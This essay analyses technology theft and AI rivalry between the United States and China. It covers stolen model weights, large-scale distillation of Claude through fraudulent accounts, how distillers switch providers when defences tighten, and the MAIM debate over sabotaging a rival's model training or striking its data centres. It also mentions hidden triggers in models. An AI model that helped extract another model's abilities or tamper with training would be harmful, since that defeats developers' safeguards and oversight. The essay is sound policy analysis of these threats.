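*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that weapons are now so complex that copying them has become much harder for everybody and no longer saves time or money. Many scholars had assumed that a rising state has an advantage because it can use the leader's research without paying for it. A modern fighter has hundreds of thousands of parts, and changing one can cause problems in many others. The people who have already solved those problems have knowledge that can't be found in any drawing.

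Gilli and Gilli compare two cases. In 1906 Britain completed HMS Dreadnought, a battleship with far more heavy guns than earlier ones, and Germany had a comparable ship in service three years later. The American F-22 stealth fighter entered service in 2005, and China was still struggling to match it when they wrote. They told Gady (2019), in *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can’t Steal Its Way to Military-Technological Superiority*, that China ought to have been an easy case for imitation because it had money, access to foreign suppliers and a large cyber-espionage effort. In an article for The Washington Post, they advised American officials to worry less about Chinese theft.

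The political scientist Robert Farley questioned the comparison because the Dreadnought mostly rearranged existing technologies, most of which Germany could make, while the F-22 depended on new ones. Gilli and Gilli took up this objection in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019). If Farley is right, the contrast between the two cases may have less to do with how the world has changed since 1906 than with the difference between copying an arrangement of parts and copying the parts themselves.

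The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) points out that many important weapons are easier to master than a stealth fighter. Plenty of industrial countries could build cruise or ballistic missiles, and whether they do seems to depend more on politics than on technical difficulty. A rival doesn't need to copy the leader's best weapon if a simpler one can defeat it.

Events since 2019 have weakened the argument further. China has now built more J-20 stealth fighters than the United States built F-22s, and it fits them with Chinese engines, though engines had been one of its main weaknesses. Outsiders can't tell how well the J-20 would do against an F-22. But if theft contributed, it did so over more than a decade and alongside heavy spending on China's own industry, which is consistent with the weaker claim that stolen plans alone are not enough.

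### What decides how much a thief gains?

| Theft | What the thief still had to supply | How fast the original was changing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Ore, reactors, trained engineers | Slowly enough for an old design to be useful | Probably two or three years saved |
| IBM System/360 | Chips, disk drives, reliable production | Quickly | Usable computers, years behind |
| East German electronics | Almost the whole chip industry | Very quickly | Fell behind more slowly |
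| Chinese stealth fighters | Engines, materials, integration of many systems | Slowly | A rival aircraft after more than a decade |

The speed of change helps explain why the bomb was a much better target for theft than the computer. A copy of the 1945 bomb was still a terrifying weapon in 1949, even though the Americans had improved their own, whereas a computer eight years out of date was a handicap. Theft therefore works best when the thief needs to reach a fixed level, such as the power to destroy a city, and worst when it needs to match a leader that keeps improving.

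What a state gains also depends on how much of the knowledge can be stolen in documents. Glitz and Meyersson mention two monks who smuggled silkworm eggs out of China in the sixth century, which allowed the Byzantine Empire to start its own silk industry. The eggs were unusually useful to steal because they could reproduce. In most industries, thieves have had to seek out people too. When Americans copied British industry in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, their agents looked for both machines and skilled workers who could run and maintain them.

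The United States did become the world's industrial leader after extensive copying, so Meyersson's remark needs qualifying. Theft alone is unlikely to put a state ahead, but it can help a country start building its own industry and skills. China may be using theft this way. *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, testimony published by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2014, attributes China's better weapons to improved manufacturing combined with access to foreign technology through trade and espionage. The East German results also suggest that states gain more from theft when they are already more capable. The Soviet Union, which had excellent physicists but poor chip factories, did much better with the bomb than with the computer.

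A frontier AI model is somewhat like the silkworm eggs, because a thief with enough chips can run the weights as they are. In other ways, AI looks more like the computer industry of the 1970s, where the machine being copied would soon be out of date.

### How did the victims respond?

The victims of these thefts mostly relied on the police, secrecy and trade controls. Fuchs went to prison, but the United States did not prosecute Hall because it could convict him only by revealing that it had broken Soviet codes. Such decisions may be common, because governments often want to protect the methods they use to find spies.

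Some of the responses to espionage backfired. The United States deported Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket engineer, on unproven suspicions of spying. He took with him tacit knowledge that would have been hard to steal, and he went on to build China's missiles. The discovery of an atomic spy in Canada in 1946 may also have reduced the already small chance of international control over nuclear weapons. Assadi expects AI espionage to increase hostility between rivals in the same way.

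No victim in these cases went to war over the theft, partly because victims usually learned of it too late. When British and American investigators identified Fuchs in 1949, the Soviet bomb was ready or nearly ready, and destroying the stolen documents would not have made Soviet scientists forget them. Americans who called for a preventive war against the Soviet Union around that time were worried about the bomb, regardless of how Moscow had obtained it. The closest a victim came to attacking a thief was when the United States planted faulty goods after Farewell, a tactic that worked only if the thief kept stealing.

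Theft has, however, helped to create programmes that other states then attacked or planned to attack. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer, took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, and Pakistan used them at Kahuta, the plant that India later considered bombing. Khan's network also sold the technology to Iran, and the centrifuges that Stuxnet damaged at Natanz descended from the designs he had stolen more than thirty years earlier. In both cases the other states feared what Pakistan or Iran might do with the technology. The Netherlands responded to the theft by trying Khan in his absence, and an appeal court later overturned his conviction.

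## How much of an AI or chip breakthrough could be stolen today?

Earlier thieves gained most when what they stole stayed useful for years, as the atomic bomb design did. A rival trying to steal an AI or chip breakthrough today could target a frontier model's weights, the methods used to build it, some of its abilities through distillation, or the chips and chipmaking technology on which all of these depend. Some of these targets would go out of date much faster than others. There is public evidence that Chinese companies or individuals have taken everything on this list except the weights, but the quality of that evidence is very uneven.

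| Target | What the thief gains | What else it needs | How soon it dates (rough judgement) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The whole model, ready to run | Chips to run it, and many more to improve on it | Months |
| Methods | Better or cheaper models of its own | Chips, data, engineers | A year or more |
| Abilities, by distillation | Some of the model's skills | A good model of its own to train | Months, but the thief can repeat it |
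| Chips | Computing power | Electricity, buildings, software | Several years |
| Chipmaking technology | Chips of its own | Machines, suppliers, experienced engineers | Many years |

### Model weights

A rival would gain the most, for the least further work, by stealing a model's weights. The thief would not have to pay for its training and could adapt the model for military use, as Mahmood (2026) points out in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, testimony from the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group.

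The number of chips a thief would need depends on what it wants to do with the model. One copy of a large model usually runs on a few servers, and China has far more than that, so it could use a stolen model for work that needs few copies, such as looking for weaknesses in foreign software. Automating office work across an economy, or running many thousands of AI researchers at once, would take many more chips. Mahmood cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, that Chinese organisations together own about a fifth as much AI computing power as Google alone. If China stole a Google model and both sides used all their chips to run it, Google could run about five copies for every Chinese one.

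Chinese developers could adapt a stolen model to a new task with fairly little computing power, but they lack the large amount needed to build its successor.

Mahmood cites a 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI in which insiders said they believed that foreign governments regularly stole model weights. He also repeats a joke by researchers at one American laboratory that it should call itself the leading Chinese AI lab because China was probably spying on everything it did. These are anonymous opinions, and nobody has publicly proven such a theft. The lag of Chinese models doesn't disprove it, since an intelligence agency might keep a stolen model for its own use instead of giving it to a company that would release it.

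### How well do the laboratories protect their secrets?

Weights should be easier to protect than methods. Few people need to handle the file that contains the weights, but Mahmood notes that many engineers, researchers and support staff have to know how a laboratory trains its models. A company could therefore secure its weights well and still lose much of the knowledge used to produce them.

RAND's recent report *AI Security Priorities* concludes that organisations are adopting AI faster than they are learning to secure it. The report draws on interviews with more than 20 leaders in industry, government and research. Its contributors think states pose threats to private laboratories that no company can handle alone, and their top priority was a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage. Their top ten also included tamper-proof hardware for storing model weights, which suggests that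 such protection is not yet standard. Some contributors work for companies that sell AI security, though RAND had independent reviewers check whether this had influenced the recommendations.

*Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026), testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, gives two reasons for the weakness. Many AI companies are young and have little experience of being targeted by skilled spies, and their business depends on giving huge numbers of people access to their technology. Andrew Lohn, who leads a research team on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, adds that the law requires little of them. California and New York require companies to report incidents and have cyber defences, but only in general terms. In the defence act for 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to write security standards for AI. According to Mahmood, the act set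 no deadline and covered only the Pentagon's contractors, and the Pentagon had published nothing by April.

None of this shows how likely a given theft is to succeed. A capable intelligence service could probably steal something valuable from most laboratories, but perhaps not the weights of their best models.

### Methods, and the people who know them

The clearest proven theft in AI involved methods. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. He had taken more than 2,000 pages in 2022 and 2023, including information about how Google runs its AI data centres. To prove economic espionage, prosecutors must show that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, but not that the government ordered it.

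Ding told a Chinese chat group that he and his colleagues had experience with Google's platform of ten thousand chips and "just need to replicate and upgrade it". The prosecution did not have to show that anybody had managed this, and earlier thefts suggest it would have been harder than he made it sound. Mahmood thinks such secrets could let Chinese developers skip years of research. That seems possible for a single technique, such as a way of keeping thousands of chips working together without interruption. It is less likely for a whole programme, because the documents describe Google's own chips and software, and a Chinese company would have to adapt them to different equipment.

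Good methods should stay useful for longer than weights, because a developer can also use them to train its next model. A rival can learn many of them legally, because researchers publish papers and change employers. Knowledge moves in both directions between America and China. According to Chan, American researchers recognise real innovations in the papers of Chinese laboratories, and up to half of the researchers at a leading AI conference in 2022 were Chinese. DeepSeek has published a design that reduces the computation a model needs to handle long texts, which other Chinese laboratories have adopted and American ones are free to use.

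Hiring is legal too, unless the new employee brings an old employer's secrets. Lohn says China attracts AI researchers with inducements, including its Thousand Talents programme, and presses some to return. Mahmood is more worried about Chinese researchers who stay in the United States. He cites a 2022 count in which about 38 per cent of the top AI researchers at American institutions had taken their first degree in China. Chinese law obliges citizens to help the intelligence services. But the same figure shows how much American AI owes to people from China. Lohn wants the United States to admit and keep more foreign researchers, since it has usually managed to retain them, to other countries' loss. The deportation of the rocket engineer Qian Xuesen shows what a country can lose by treating such people as spies.

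Lohn also expects tacit knowledge to become easier to steal, because a company that wants AI agents to do its work has to write down how that work is done. A thief who could once copy only a blueprint might then also be able to copy the know-how needed to use it. If Lohn is right, the need for tacit knowledge will hinder industrial espionage less than it did during the Cold War, when it was one of the main obstacles.

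### Distillation

A developer can distil a rival's model without copying any files, but it must already have a model of its own to train. The stronger model's answers are most valuable when they include the reasoning that led to them, so American developers now try to hide that reasoning.

In a memo to a House committee on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of distilling its models, according to Mahmood. Anthropic gave figures for its own models later that month in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, three Chinese developers, had held more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September it published much larger figures in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which accuses seven Chinese laboratories.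 SenseTime, one of the seven, allegedly bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. For five of the others Anthropic gave totals:

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Alleged exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
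| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The rows cover different periods, so they don't form a ranking. Some of the exchanges may not have become training data, because Anthropic says some developers also used Claude to help with their own research or to answer customers' questions.

Even the largest of these totals is small compared with the data used to train a model from scratch. If each of Alibaba's alleged exchanges contained 2,000 tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write), they would come to about 300 billion tokens. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 14.8 trillion, roughly fifty times as many. Distillation can therefore improve a model, but the developer still needs the chips to build that model first.

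In an April memo, the White House also accused foreign actors, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, warned that distillation could remove a model's safeguards, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory entitled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and claimed that distillation was the core of these companies' AI development.

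The agencies said that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* rightly notes that this doesn't mean the government directed them. On this evidence, the campaigns look more like companies trying to catch up cheaply than a state operation, although the state may share the benefits. Just Security, a journal of national security law, published an argument that government should act because the extracted abilities could reach China's military and intelligence services.

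China rejects the accusations. Its embassy in Washington called the April claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer, and said that Beijing attached great importance to intellectual property, according to TechRadar. In September an embassy spokesman called the advisory a deliberate attack on China's progress in AI. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's questions, though Moonshot has previously denied building its models through distillation. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reported that China had also threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

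### How strong is the case against the Chinese developers?

No court has ruled on these claims, and the accusers have not published the records that would let outsiders check them. Anthropic also has commercial reasons to complain about cheaper competitors, and has long supported export controls on chips. But Google, OpenAI and xAI have made similar accusations, and three government agencies have endorsed a detailed version. Large-scale distillation probably took place, even if some of the figures turn out to be wrong.

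A model identifying itself as Claude is often cited as evidence of theft, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. The Free Press' *How China Is Stealing America's AI* (2026) notes that Moonshot's Kimi K3 has done this, and concludes that Moonshot trained it on huge amounts of Claude's output. That may be true, but the internet is full of text written by American models, and a developer that collected enough of it could get the same result by accident.

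The law is also unsettled. Developers routinely distil their own models, and Apple pays Google for permission to distil Gemini. Distilling without permission breaks the American companies' terms of use, but Lohn says it is unclear whether it violates the laws on computer fraud, copyright or economic espionage. Paying with stolen cards, which Anthropic also alleges, is a crime whatever the purpose. A bill introduced in the Senate in April would help make unauthorised distillation explicitly illegal, though Lohn doubts it is strong enough. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, also doubts that the government's plans will frighten Chinese laboratories.

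Other governments may be less sympathetic to American developers' complaints of theft because American developers have been accused of taking other people's work. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's accusations alongside the $1.5 billion the company agreed in 2025 to pay authors, who had accused it of downloading pirated copies of their books for training. The payment has no bearing on whether Anthropic's own accusations are true.

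### How much does distillation help?

Mahmood and Chan disagreed about this at the same House hearing. Mahmood argued that Chinese models have stayed a few months behind American ones too consistently for independent research to be the likely cause, and that distillation would explain the pattern. Chan replied, in effect, that distillation can improve a model only so much and does not fully account for China's progress.

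Chan's argument is stronger. A steady lag is consistent with distillation, but also with anything else that reaches China after a delay, such as published research, experienced staff or smuggled chips. It could also result from Chinese laboratories using similar methods with less computing power. But Anthropic says that in its own experiments, distillation produced large gains in coding and reasoning from fewer exchanges than the Chinese campaigns had collected. Both men could be partly right if distillation substantially improves models that were already good.

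A better test of Mahmood's case may be under way. Anthropic claims that its latest defences have cut the data distillers extract by 90 to 99 per cent, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. If other American developers managed the same and Chinese models then fell further behind, his case would be much stronger. For now, distillers can switch to another developer's models. The same article describes an unverified report that DeepSeek and Moonshot turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra after Anthropic tightened its controls. OpenAI said on 30 September that it had disrupted a campaign involving more than 15,000 users and linked some of them to Moonshot.

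Anthropic expects to have to keep updating its defences as others find ways round them. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reports that the company acknowledges it has not yet seen a highly sophisticated and persistent attempt to get round the new ones. Martindale considers direct distillation easier to stop than the trade in transcripts of other users' conversations.

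Distillers also take risks. The September advisory recommended that companies quietly give worse answers to suspected distillers, much as the United States once planted faulty goods on Soviet buyers. Lohn says that code leaked from Anthropic in 2026 already contained a routine meant to spoil models trained on its output. A distiller may also give away more information than it gains. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude. The requests included surveillance data from a user Anthropic thinks was linked to the Chinese military, and login details for a Russian government database connected to the defence ministry.

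### Chips and chipmaking

A rival can smuggle chips but can't copy them like files, so it must obtain every chip it uses. Lohn says that Chinese companies have smuggled billions of dollars' worth of restricted AI chips. This is normally a breach of export controls rather than theft, because someone pays for the chips. American prosecutors have charged several people over alleged shipments of this kind.

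China has not bought all the chips it legally could. The United States relaxed some of its controls in late 2025, but according to Lohn, the commerce secretary told the Senate in April 2026 that China had bought none of the newly allowed chips. Beijing apparently preferred to support its own chipmakers, even if that meant shortages. A government that believed it was months from losing a decisive race would probably have bought the chips.

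Domestic chips supplied 41 per cent of the Chinese AI chip market in 2025, according to figures Chan cites, whereas the American company Nvidia held 90 per cent or more before 2023. China's main limit is now its capacity to manufacture advanced chips. Chinese chipmakers cannot buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, so they make each fine pattern in several steps on older equipment, which costs more and ruins more chips. They hope to increase their output of advanced chips fivefold within two years. Stolen AI weights would be more useful to China as this supply grew.

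Theft and recruitment have both contributed to Chinese chipmaking, but courts have confirmed only some of the alleged thefts. In 2020 the Taiwanese company UMC pleaded guilty in the United States to stealing a trade secret from Micron, an American memory-chip maker, and paid a $60 million fine. Prosecutors said the theft was meant to help Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese state-backed firm, but a judge acquitted Jinhua in 2024. South Korean courts have jailed a former Samsung manager for passing memory-chip technology to a Chinese competitor. Legal hiring may have mattered more. Liang Mong-song, a Taiwanese engineer who had worked on advanced processes at both TSMC and Samsung, joined China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, in 2017 and helped run it.

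The most important case, still unfinished, is a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine built by a laboratory in Shenzhen, according to a Reuters report that Chan cites. Former ASML engineers reportedly worked on it. Chan thinks commercial use is probably years away, and Lohn points out that even with stolen designs, keeping such a machine running takes decades of experience spread across teams of engineers. But if China gets one working in 2030, it will still be able to make very useful chips, whereas an AI model stolen in 2026 will probably be obsolete by then.

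### What would theft add to a lag of seven months?

Since 2023, Chinese models have reached a given score an average of seven months after the first American model did, according to a January 2026 Epoch AI estimate that Mahmood cites. Lohn puts the usual lag at about half a year.

Stolen weights are worth less to a rival that is only a short way behind. If a rival is seven months behind and needs two months to steal a new model and put it to use, the theft gives it that level of ability five months before its own developers would have reached it. By the end of those five months, the leader would have a better model. Five months could be very valuable in a war, or if AI had begun to improve itself rapidly. In ordinary times, it might not justify a risky operation, especially when distillation and published research already provide some of the benefit.

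If the lag grew to two years, the same theft would gain China 22 months. A wider American lead would therefore make theft more attractive, up to the point where China lacked the chips to run what it stole. The lag is as short as it is partly because of the methods described above, so better defences against distillation might lengthen it and make the weights more valuable.

Secrecy would have a similar effect. Epoch's estimate compares models that outsiders can test. If American companies kept their best models to themselves for six months before release, a rival seven months behind the public models would be 13 months behind the best ones. Stealing an unreleased model would then save the rival 11 months instead of five. The rival would also have fewer alternatives to theft, because distilling a model requires access to its outputs.

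### Why China's motives may be growing

Lohn told the commission that until recently China had limited motives for stealing AI. Like Chan, he believes that China is trying to spread cheap, good-enough models as widely as possible rather than racing for AGI. It already leads in models with freely available weights. Beijing also distrusts foreign technology, because the United States could cut off the supply and a foreign model might carry its makers' political views or hidden triggers that change its behaviour. This last fear would also apply to stolen weights.

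Lohn thinks this is changing because the best models have started to give their owners a practical advantage, above all in cybersecurity. His main example is Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and withheld from the public because of its skill at finding weaknesses in software. China could test earlier American models by opening an account, but he argues that it would have to steal Mythos to learn what the model could do. AI companies also hold lists of thousands of unfixed software flaws. A spy who copied such a list could use it without any AI chips, though the list would lose value as people fixed the flaws.

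Little public evidence has emerged since then. Security Management, a trade magazine, reported that days before Lohn testified, Anthropic said it was investigating claims that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos. Access to a model gives a thief much less than its weights would. In September Anthropic reported that it had seen no attempts to distil either Mythos Preview or its successor, Mythos 5, neither of which is open to the public. This is consistent with the idea that withholding a model protects it from distillation, but it is little evidence of whether anyone has tried to steal the weights.

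If Lohn is right, withholding the best models replaces the nuisance of distillation with a more serious danger. Distillation gives a Chinese company part of what a model can do, and the American developer can often see it happening. The remaining methods require spies or hackers, which the Chinese state is better at providing than a private company is.

### What could the United States take from China?

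If China made the breakthrough, the United States might not need to steal it. Chinese developers often publish their models' weights, and American companies such as Airbnb already run Chinese models. A breakthrough released this way would be available to everyone within hours. China would presumably stop publishing if it believed a model gave it a decisive advantage, and the United States would then have to rely on espionage.

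A successful theft of weights would probably help the United States more than China, because American companies have far more chips to run and improve a stolen model on. A Chinese breakthrough in chipmaking would be harder to steal, because the knowledge would lie mostly with engineers and suppliers in China. Chinese firms face the same problem with ASML's machines.

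## Could an attack stop a foreign AI programme?

A rival that could not steal an AI breakthrough, or feared it too much to want a copy, might try to wreck the leader's programme instead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to do this, and set out their theory of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. Much of the later debate about attacks on AI projects has been about whether they are right.

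### What MAIM claims

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that rivals have good reason to stop a state that is close to building superintelligence. The state could use the system to dominate them, or it could lose control of the system and endanger everyone. A state that foresees its rivals' response should decide against trying to dominate them through AI.

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a series of escalating responses. A rival would begin with espionage, to learn what the leader is doing, and could go on to covert sabotage that spoils the training of a model. Open cyberattacks would come next, then physical strikes on data centres, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the leader a chance to back down before the next.

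The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stand-off in which neither side can attack without being ruined in return. But under MAD a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM it strikes first to disable a project. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to the theory's critics, compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They call such a strike preemption, but on the usual definition it is prevention, because the state leading in AI is not about to attack anyone. They argue, however, that a rival would see a foreign superintelligence as an imminent threat to its existence.

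They also think the leader could not easily protect itself. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. Security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and effort that the leader would otherwise put into AI, so it might fall behind. This last point assumes a close race, since a leader two years ahead could spend some of that time on its defences and still be ahead.

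### Is MAIM already in force?

*Superintelligence Strategy* claims that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, though in places it says only that they are approaching it. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article by the theory's authors, makes the weaker prediction that MAIM will become the default.

There is little public sign so far that governments think the way MAIM requires. Wildeford and Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, note that governments treat training an AI model as normal and firing missiles at a data centre as unthinkable. MAIM needs something close to the reverse. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND finds that neither Washington nor Beijing seems to be thinking in these terms. In July 2026 *AI Security Priorities* called the lack of a clear American policy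 on deterring theft and sabotage of AI a "significant gap". It proposed a detailed, mostly classified plan for officials and a vaguer public statement for adversaries. Washington had apparently not decided how it would respond to an attack on American AI, let alone when it would attack another country's.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies need little reason to spy on foreign AI, and that military hackers prepare attacks on rivals' technology as part of their job. They are probably right, which would mean that states are already spying, at the bottom of the ladder, and have prepared some of the cyberattacks in the middle. But a threat deters only if it changes what the other side does, and American companies have kept building. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Amazon alone committed $220 billion to expanding its infrastructure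 in 2026. The theory's defenders could say that nobody has yet come close enough to superintelligence to provoke an attack. MAIM would then be a forecast about a later stage, and its accuracy would depend on whether an attack could work.

### How long would an attack delay the leader?

Since the leader can keep copies of its weights elsewhere, bombing a data centre mainly costs it computing power and time.

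The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence. Its essay *Refining MAIM* (2025) predicts that sabotage would slow a programme but not halt it. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice tampering, even if not at once, and could go back to an earlier saved version. A cyberattack that damages equipment would have to reach different kinds of hardware run by different organisations, and operators could turn off the power once they saw what was happening. The Stuxnet cyberattack was aimed at a single plant and still ruined only about a tenth of the centrifuges there.

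Bombing has a similar problem. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a RAND commentary, was one of the first critiques of MAIM. One of its main objections, which Mazarr has since restated, is that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

A calculation shows why the number of targets matters. Suppose the leader's stock of AI chips doubles every year, so next year's deliveries will equal everything it owns today. If an attack destroys a fraction f of the stock but spares the chip factories, the stock returns to its old level after log₂(1 + f) years.

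| Share of chips destroyed | Time to regain the old level |
|---|---|
| 10% | Under 2 months |
| 50% | 7 months |
| 90% | 11 months |
| 100% | 12 months |

The leader would also have to replace buildings and power supplies, which could take longer than replacing the chips. But it could move work to the surviving machines. If its most important project needed a fifth of its chips, it could lose half of all its chips and still run that project at full speed by taking computing power from ordinary customers. To slow that project, the rival would have to destroy more than four-fifths of the chips, or know which machines the project used and hit them before the leader moved the work. Stopping the supply of new chips would do more lasting harm, but for leading-edge chips that mostly means attacking or blockading Taiwan.

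Hendrycks and Khoja answer that frontier AI depends on a limited number of enormous sites. That is true of training today, and it makes the largest projects more vulnerable than one would guess from the number of chips, but it may not remain true. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that better algorithms and hardware, along with training spread across many locations, will eventually make big data centres unnecessary for progress beyond the present frontier.

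A short delay could still be useful to the rival. If the leader is seven months ahead, about the average American lead over China, an attack that delays it by six months almost closes the gap. But a rival so close behind has less reason to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that once AI systems do AI research by themselves, a lead of a few months could turn into a huge difference in ability. If so, a six-month delay might matter a great deal, provided it came before the rapid progress started.

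In his review of the debate, Delaney adds a way to do damage without destroying anything. If China tampered with an American model during training, or merely claimed that it had, the United States might not trust the model for military work. This could delay the use of a new system longer than losing some chips would. A bluff would probably work only until the developers had checked or retrained the model.

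### The Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centres

The first evidence of what a military attack would do to a large cloud company came on 1 March 2026, when Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain with a strike nearby. The Uptime Institute called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

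The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and the water used to put out fires ruined more equipment. AWS divides each region into availability zones, separate groups of data centres, so that customers can carry on if one zone fails. Two of the three zones in the UAE went offline. The strikes disrupted banking, payments, ride-hailing and food delivery in the region.

Iran hit the sites again over the following weeks. During a truce that spring, Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* reported that AWS had suspended billing and warned that repairs would take several months. In April Bahrain lost a second zone, which took the whole AWS region there offline. It was still offline in mid-September, when AWS announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian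 strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). AWS was still working on the other two UAE zones and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

The strikes support Hendrycks and Khoja on vulnerability. Drones and missiles put large commercial facilities out of action for months, and AWS admitted that the damage in Bahrain exceeded what its backup arrangements could withstand. The strikes also support their critics, because most customers had moved to other regions before Bahrain went offline. An AI developer with its weights stored on another continent would have kept its model and lost only some capacity. There is also no public evidence that these sites were used to train frontier models, so the strikes do not show how much an attack would delay such a project.

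Iran's reasons were also quite different from those in MAIM. The day after American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, Iranian drones hit AWS as part of a barrage against Gulf states, according to Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers*. Those states hosted American bases. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they chose the Bahrain site because it did work for the American military, and did not claim to be stopping a breakthrough in AI.

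Iran was already under bombardment, so it risked much less by hitting a data centre than China would in peacetime. Its targets were in small neighbouring countries within easy reach of its drones, rather than in the United States. The episode is good evidence that a state at war will attack data centres, but no evidence that a state would start a war to destroy them. It also suggests that if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan, their AI facilities would be obvious targets. Delaney thinks attacks on American soil would then seem less outlandish.

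*Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, a Reuters report carried by The Times of Israel in September, says the UAE government is revising plans for a major AI data-centre project and considering scattered sites and underground, blast-resistant construction. Hendrycks and Khoja think such protection is too difficult and costly for a state in a race. The UAE has not yet committed to it, but may judge the cost differently after seeing drone strikes.

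### When would the rival act?

MAIM also depends on the rival seeing the danger in time. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that foreign progress is harder to observe than the MAIM proposal assumes. MIRI thinks Hendrycks's proposed line, fully automated AI research, comes too late, because by then the leader might be so close to a decisive system that the rival would have no time to respond. An AI's ability to do research is also tied to its general programming skill, so a company could approach the line while building an ordinary commercial product.

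Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years between fully automated research and superintelligence. If those projections are right, there is time for a cyberattack, and perhaps for some warnings first. But the projections disagree and nobody has seen the process happen, so a rival that wanted to be safe would have to act early, when its evidence was weakest.

MIRI's other objection is that the theory is circular. *Superintelligence Strategy* says that a state could use the threat of an attack to demand inspections, but MIRI points out that the state would need something like inspections to know when to make the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja reply, in effect, that spies can provide enough information at the start and that formal inspection can follow. This is plausible for a project that spies have already penetrated, but it does not help with one they have missed,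 where the rival most needs inspectors.

They are more persuasive when they argue that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and no state has tested the threshold. But everyone would notice if the power grid went down, so the only doubt would be how Washington would respond. With AI, the rival may not know whether the line has been crossed, so the leading state could cross it and hope not to be caught.

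Rehman and his RAND colleagues fear the result would be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other almost paranoidly and misreads what it sees. Hendrycks and Khoja say this objection applies to any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They have a point, since a frightened government might attack even if it had never heard of the theory. But a doctrine that encourages both sides to prepare attacks, and to treat certain research as grounds for them, could make the problem worse. The doctrine would help only if the accompanying talks and inspections reduced fear more than the preparations increased it.

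### Would the leader hit back?

Wildeford and Delaney's most serious objection is that the leader could deter the attack. In 2018 the first Trump administration stated in its nuclear policy that the United States might respond to a severe cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A missile strike on American soil would be even more dangerous. Delaney notes that China apparently has no long-range missile that the Americans would know was non-nuclear if China fired it at the United States. Officials in Washington would have minutes to guess whether the warheads were nuclear.

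The rival's options therefore look roughly like this. The entries are judgements, not measurements.

| Step | Delay to the leader | Risk of a violent response |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | None | Very low |
| Covert sabotage | Days to months | Low, if the leader cannot prove who did it |
| Open cyberattack | Weeks to months | Moderate |
| Strikes on data centres | Months, perhaps years if the attack is very large | High |
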